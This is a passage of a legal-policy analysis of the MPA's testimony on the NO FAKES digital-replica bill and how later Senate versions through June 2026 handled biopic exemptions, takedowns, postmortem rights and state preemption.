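Sheffner's argument leaves out the living actors who might have played the part. Rothman worried that a market in dead performers would divert work from the living. Still, a right that heirs can sell would only make dead actors more expensive, so it wouldn't protect living ones very well. The studios had already accepted terms on replicas of dead union members in their 2023 contract with SAG-AFTRA. Sheffner replied that private parties can agree to limits on speech that Congress couldn't impose. He was right, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

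### Biopics and exemptions

The sharpest disagreement was over films about living artists. Barnett objected that a studio could use AI to put her face, voice and body into a film of her life without asking her. She said audiences view an actor's performance with some skepticism, but a film with her face and voice would look like an autobiography. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)* (2024), she added that her refusal wouldn't censor anyone, because the studio could still hire an actor.

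Sheffner saw a replica in a biopic as a more realistic version of the make-up that turned Gary Oldman into Winston Churchill. He argued that filmmakers should need consent to replace a performer but not to depict one. That distinction works for Oldman's Churchill, but it is much less clear when a replica of FKA twigs plays FKA twigs, since the replica both depicts her and does work she could have done herself. The MPA offered a safeguard under which a film would lose its exemption if its makers intended to pass it off as an authentic recording in which the person took part, and succeeded. A studio that openly advertised its AI star would probably keep the exemption, so the safeguard wouldn't give FKA twigs the veto she wanted.

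Coons raised the concern that some people consider any work about a celebrity newsworthy, and that on this view the exemptions could leave the rule with little effect. Sheffner answered that state publicity laws had included similar exemptions for about 25 years without this kind of abuse. But those laws mostly concern advertisements and merchandise. Sheffner himself said in written answers that the MPA knew of no claim under any of the newer state laws on replicas in expressive works, so there was almost no experience to draw on.

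Sheffner had better evidence that laws without exemptions cause harm. Christopher Porco, who is serving a life sentence for murdering his father and trying to murder his mother, sued the television channel Lifetime in 2013 over a docudrama about the case. He relied on a 1903 New York privacy law that has no exemption for expressive works. A judge barred the broadcast before an appeals court lifted the order, and Lifetime did not win the case until 2021. But when college athletes sued ESPN and other networks in Tennessee over broadcasts of their games, the court dismissed the case early because the state's statute exempted sports broadcasts, and the appeals court affirmed in three paragraphs. Case-by-case balancing may eventually reach the right answer, but few independent film-makers could afford eight years of litigation.

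The MPA had also opposed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law on the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, mainly for this reason. The act lists exemptions for parody, criticism and people depicted as themselves, but they apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. A court therefore has to decide the constitutional question before it can apply an exemption, and Sheffner called the exemptions a "virtual nullity". He also thought it absurd that the right could last forever if someone kept exploiting it commercially. Kyncl, by contrast, strongly supported the act in *Written Remarks for the Record* (2024). He wanted Congress to respect the First Amendment without going further than it requires.

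### Takedowns, licences and state law

Tillis asked all the witnesses whether the bill should include takedown notices. Sheffner was open to them but didn't want to copy the system in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. He called that system complex and, citing the Copyright Office, out of balance, but didn't say what a better one would look like. He also warned that people might use notices to remove portrayals they simply disliked. He had known since the 2008 campaign that a weak claim can take down a lawful video.

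SAG-AFTRA had the opposite worry, because users had often answered its copyright notices with baseless counter-notices, betting that the union wouldn't sue. The union asked for "notice and stay down", with no counter-notices, in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024). In *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey*, Ramsey (2024) considered counter-notices essential and wanted platforms to be able to restore lawful material at once. She pointed out that no public register records who owns a voice, so an impostor could send a notice in someone else's name. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Graham Davies* (2024), Davies feared that uncertain liability would lead services to remove lawful work, and asked for complete immunity for services that act on a notice. Ramsey's plan seems the best because it gives the accused user a say and still lets a performer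 get a replica removed quickly.

Under the draft, people could license their replicas only with a lawyer or under a union agreement. Sheffner opposed this, noting that Americans can buy a house or adopt a child without a lawyer. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since buying a house, unlike licensing a replica, doesn't give someone else control over the buyer's likeness. Crabtree-Ireland supported the rule and suggested a seven-year limit on licences, citing Olivia de Havilland's fight against the old studio contracts. Sheffner also cited de Havilland in his testimony, but for the suit she lost in 2018 over her portrayal in a television docudrama.

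The witnesses agreed more about state law. Sheffner wrote that every witness who addressed the question at the hearing wanted the federal statute to override state laws. Crabtree-Ireland accepted this for replicas in films, programmes and sound recordings, which is close to what the MPA wanted. But in her written answers, Barnett wanted states to remain free to add their own protections.

### *Zacchini* and *Stevens*

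Sheffner's use of two Supreme Court cases is open to question. One is *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Court's only decision on the right of publicity. A television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire act from an Ohio county fair, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the performer's claim. In his testimony, Sheffner read the case narrowly, as one about taking a whole performance, which is more like copying a work than using someone's identity. Three weeks later, in his written answers, he cited it to support the interest in protecting performers' livelihoods, because the Court had mentioned the performer's ability to earn a living.

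These two uses of *Zacchini* are hard to combine. The makers of the fake Drake song did not broadcast any of Drake's actual performances, so the case doesn't help him if it applies only when someone takes an entire act. If it protects a performer's livelihood more generally, it may support a broader right than the MPA wanted. Crabtree-Ireland argued that the Court had never required that an entire act be taken. Ramsey observed at the hearing that the broadcast in *Zacchini* was a news report, so publicity claims do sometimes reach non-commercial speech. She thought the case would probably support a narrow law against replacing living performers, but that it settled little else. Sheffner could have taken the same position by arguing that a convincing replica does the same economic harm as a stolen act. That argument is reasonable, but it extends *Zacchini* by analogy, which a court could refuse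 to do.

*Stevens* casts doubt on the exemptions Sheffner proposed. The animal cruelty statute in that case exempted depictions with serious religious, political, scientific, educational, journalistic, historical or artistic value. Sheffner quoted this exemption in a footnote to his written answers and noted that it had not saved the law. Yet he wanted Congress to exempt works of "political, public interest, educational, or newsworthy value", a similar list. Such lists are risky because the First Amendment also protects speech with no obvious value, and because a judge still has to decide what is newsworthy, much as under the Tennessee law he criticised.

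Sheffner's proposal compares favourably with the law struck down in *Stevens*. He didn't require a work's value to be "serious", and he named kinds of work that a judge can easily recognise, such as parodies and biopics. Most importantly, he wanted a right so narrow that most protected speech would never need an exemption. His proposal therefore depends more on the scope of the right than on the exemptions. If Congress adopted his exemptions but kept the draft's broad right, it could repeat the mistake it made in the earlier law.

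## What later NO FAKES bills took from his proposals

The NO FAKES bills kept the broad right that Sheffner had argued against but included some of the limits he wanted for film-makers. The first formal bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024), appeared on 31 July 2024, three months after he testified. Its four sponsors reintroduced it with changes in April 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) and revised it again in May 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the 2026 bill in June.

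| Issue | MPA's request, spring 2024 | Committee text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Living professional performers | Everyone, living or dead |
| Deception | Required | Not required, and a disclaimer is no defence |
| Digital replica | So realistic that a reasonable observer would believe it was the person's own performance | "Highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as the person |
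| Exemptions | Fixed list, with biopics however fictionalised and works of political, educational or news value | Fixed list, with biographical works including "some degree of fictionalization" |
| After death | No right | Ten years, renewable up to 70 |
| Licences | No lawyer or union needed | No lawyer or union needed, but a ten-year limit for the living |
| Takedowns | Possible, but not on the copyright model | Notices and counter-notices much like the copyright model, plus blocking of identical copies |
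| State law | Federal law overrides it for expressive works | Most laws in existence on 2 January 2025 survive |

Similar wording doesn't prove that Sheffner's testimony caused a change. Other witnesses asked for some of the same things, and the MPA had also offered the sponsors specific edits.

The bills' clearest move toward his proposals was on licences. Since 2024 they have dropped the draft's requirement for a lawyer or a union agreement, and have required only a signed, written licence with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence also needs court approval and lasts at most five years. These conditions do not apply where a union contract covers replicas, as the studios' contract with SAG-AFTRA does.

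### Who is protected, and from what

All three bills protect office workers as well as film stars. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, gives the example of a Baltimore school principal whose athletic director faced charges over a fake recording of racist remarks. The MPA's narrower right wouldn't have helped the principal, who would have had to rely on defamation law.

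The sponsors softened the draft's strict liability for makers of replicas. The 2024 bill required a defendant to know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the material was an unauthorised replica. This would protect a broadcaster who is fooled by a fake, but not a director who makes a replica without permission and wrongly thinks an exemption applies. In versions of the bill since 2025, making a replica is not in itself a violation, so a studio could try out a digital performance in the editing room and ask for consent before releasing it.

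The definition is looser than the New York wording Sheffner recommended. The phrase "highly realistic" excludes the cartoons he worried about. But a court would have to decide whether it covers a slightly robotic voice clone that listeners might recognise as Drake without believing he sang the song.

The definition also covers a recording in which the person actually performed, if someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance. The MPA's version covered only new works. In his written answers, Sheffner had warned that a replica right could stop copyright owners from using their own films. He cited Rothman's view that, unless a contract forbids it, an owner should have some freedom to make related uses of a work in which someone appeared with permission. The bills partly address this by excluding authorised sampling, remixing and remastering. A studio that used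 AI to rewrite an actor's lines after filming might still need the actor's consent.

### Exemptions for films

On the MPA's behalf, Sheffner asked for the bracketed word "dramatization" in the draft's exemption for depicting people as themselves to be replaced with "fictionalization", because dramatizing a book just means adapting it. The later bills use "fictionalization", but they allow only "some degree" of it, while he wanted them to allow any degree.

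This could matter for alternative history. In his testimony, Sheffner gave the example of *For All Mankind*, a series in which John Lennon survives 1980 and criticises President Reagan in an interview. A replica of Lennon in that scene may not count as historical or biographical with some fictionalisation. The MPA's wording would have protected it, and its proposed exemption for works of political or educational value, which the sponsors left out, might have done so too. The producers could still argue that the scene was commentary or satire.

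The sponsors also tightened the safeguard against deceptive biopics, which in the MPA's version required an intent to deceive. Under the bills, a false impression is enough. A clear credit might help prevent that impression, although a disclaimer is not a defence in itself.

If a film's soundtrack uses an AI-made recording of a singer's voice, the biographical exemption applies only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. Sheffner had criticised Tennessee's ELVIS Act for attaching the same condition to its exemptions. In NO FAKES, the condition applies only to this kind of use, but the use is important to studios because so many biopics are about musicians.

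### Rights after death

The 2024 bill cut the draft's 70-year right for heirs to ten years. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they showed recent, authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. This was a sensible compromise between the MPA and the performers, since rights no longer in use would lapse.

The June 2026 amendment undid much of the compromise. It treats the continued sale of a film or recording as public use if the person is identifiable in it. The heirs of a star whose films are still on sale could therefore renew the right by doing little more than filing paperwork. The amendment also lets the heirs of people who died at least ten years before enactment register a right if there has been recent use. Lennon's heirs could probably do so and keep control of replicas of him until 2050.

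Sheffner told the Senate that a replica right "must apply only to living performers" to survive strict scrutiny. If he was right, the postmortem rights in the bill the MPA now supports are unconstitutional. The bills include a severability clause, under which a court could strike down those rights and leave the rest in force.

### Takedowns

Sheffner didn't want to import the copyright takedown system, but the sponsors wrote a similar one into the bills. A platform would avoid liability by removing a replica as soon as feasible after a valid notice. Since 2025, the bills have also required sites that mainly host users' uploads to block later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code used to detect identical files. This is a limited form of the "notice and stay down" rule that SAG-AFTRA wanted.

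The sponsors took the danger of false notices more seriously over time. The penalty for a knowing misrepresentation rose from $5,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, and a sender's failure to consider the claim in good faith now counts as one. Under the first two bills, a platform could safely restore a video only if the user sued the sender within 14 days. The 2026 bill added counter-notices, which Ramsey had called essential.

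The new procedure still favours the person who complains. A notice needs only an electronic signature, but a counter-notice needs a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and doesn't have to restore it even if nobody sues. The McCain campaign complained about a similar wait in 2008, and a campaign that used a replica in a lawful parody would be no better off under the new procedure.

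### Which state laws survive

The MPA wanted one national rule for replicas in expressive works. The Senate's 2026 text overrides state law in principle, but preserves any digital-replica claim available under a state's statutes or common law on 2 January 2025. Sheffner had identified three state laws on replicas in expressive works, which New York passed in 2020, Louisiana in 2022 and Tennessee in 2024. All three were in force before the cut-off, so they would survive. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026), a law firm's client alert, reaches the same conclusion about Tennessee.

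A film that qualified for a federal exemption could therefore still face a claim in Tennessee, under the law the MPA had opposed. The New York and Louisiana laws should worry studios less, since Sheffner had recommended their definitions and exemptions as models. The sponsors first proposed the cut-off date five months in advance, which gave states time to pass more laws. They have kept the same date ever since, so the bill would now override state laws passed in 2025 and 2026, except those on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, and leave earlier ones in force.

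### The MPA's support

The MPA endorsed the bill on the day the senators introduced it. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, praised the safeguards for biopics, docudramas, parody and satire, and said any law would need them to be "durable" (Motion Picture Association, 2024). When the senators reintroduced the bill, Rivkin gave another reason for supporting it, which was that nobody would benefit from 50 different state laws (*MPA Chairman and CEO Charles Rivkin’s Remarks at Press Conference*, Rivkin, 2025). The association also backed the 2026 version.

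None of these statements explains why the MPA gave up its demand for a right limited to living performers. The exemptions probably mattered more, because they cover most of the ways studios depict real people. The studios already knew some of the new duties from their contract with SAG-AFTRA. Without a federal law, more states might have copied Tennessee's law.

Sheffner spoke at a Patent and Trademark Office roundtable in Alexandria, Virginia, on 5 August 2024, five days after the endorsement. The transcript, the USPTO's *Name, Image, and Likeness Protection in the Age of AI* (2024), lists him first among the in-person speakers. According to Complete Music Update's *New digital replica right must not “inadvertently chill” legitimate use of AI* (2024), he said the studios supported new protections for performers, but the film industry didn't want those protections to restrict legitimate storytelling.

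On 29 October 2025 he joined a panel on synthetic media held by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. In his slides, *Practical Considerations in a New IP Right* (Sheffner, 2025), he used the limits of existing publicity laws to explain why the United States needed a new one. He had described the same limits to the Senate in 2024, but mainly as reasons for caution.

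### The committee vote and the remaining objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026. It also adopted an amendment protecting people whose replicas resemble someone by coincidence, if the person resembled isn't publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. This could help a studio that generates a face for a background character if a stranger who looks the same later complains.

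Some senators had reservations about the bill despite the committee's vote. Senator Mike Lee said it raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech", as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. Ted Cruz called the subject "complicated and fraught with peril". Lee, Cruz and Eric Schmitt voted to advance the bill but wanted more speech protections before the full Senate considered it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Alex Padilla thought the revised bill was much improved but was still concerned about the duties it would place on streaming services, game developers and platforms of all sizes.

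NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material, and the penalties support this argument. A platform that leaves up an unlawful replica after a notice risks $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 if it hasn't made a good-faith effort to comply, but it risks very little by removing a lawful parody. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video isn't a replica would owe only actual damages. The bill doesn't give the same relief to a platform that reasonably believes a replica is parody. Extending this relief to exemptions such as parody would be a simple improvement.

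The Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a letter opposing the bill as written, S&P Global (2026) reported. Public Knowledge didn't oppose the bill but wanted a major overhaul, partly because people could lose control of their own likenesses. Its lawyer, Meredith Rose, warned that creditors might take someone's likeness rights in a bankruptcy, and that a large company might buy a photo app to get the rights its users had licensed. The committee's text bars transferring a living person's right through bankruptcy or debt collection, but it doesn't clearly stop a company from acquiring licences by buying the business that holds them.

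Performers' groups have mostly supported the bill, though it gives them less than they asked for. SAG-AFTRA published an open letter in favour with more than 16,000 signatures. The right would still end after 70 years at most, whereas Crabtree-Ireland wanted it to last forever, and licences could run for ten years instead of the seven he proposed. FKA twigs still couldn't veto a replica of herself in a biopic unless the film gave the impression that she took part. Her point that such a veto would censor nobody remains the best argument for a stronger bill. Music publishers want protection against the unlicensed use of songs to train AI, which the bill doesn't address.

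The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 24 June 2026, and it went on the calendar as No. 446. The House Judiciary Committee had not yet acted on the companion bill. Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to include NO FAKES in a larger package on AI and children's safety. The lobbyist James (2026) suggested in *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* that the sponsors might instead attach the bill to a year-end spending bill, as Congress did with three intellectual property measures in 2020. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the bill has moved since June. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.
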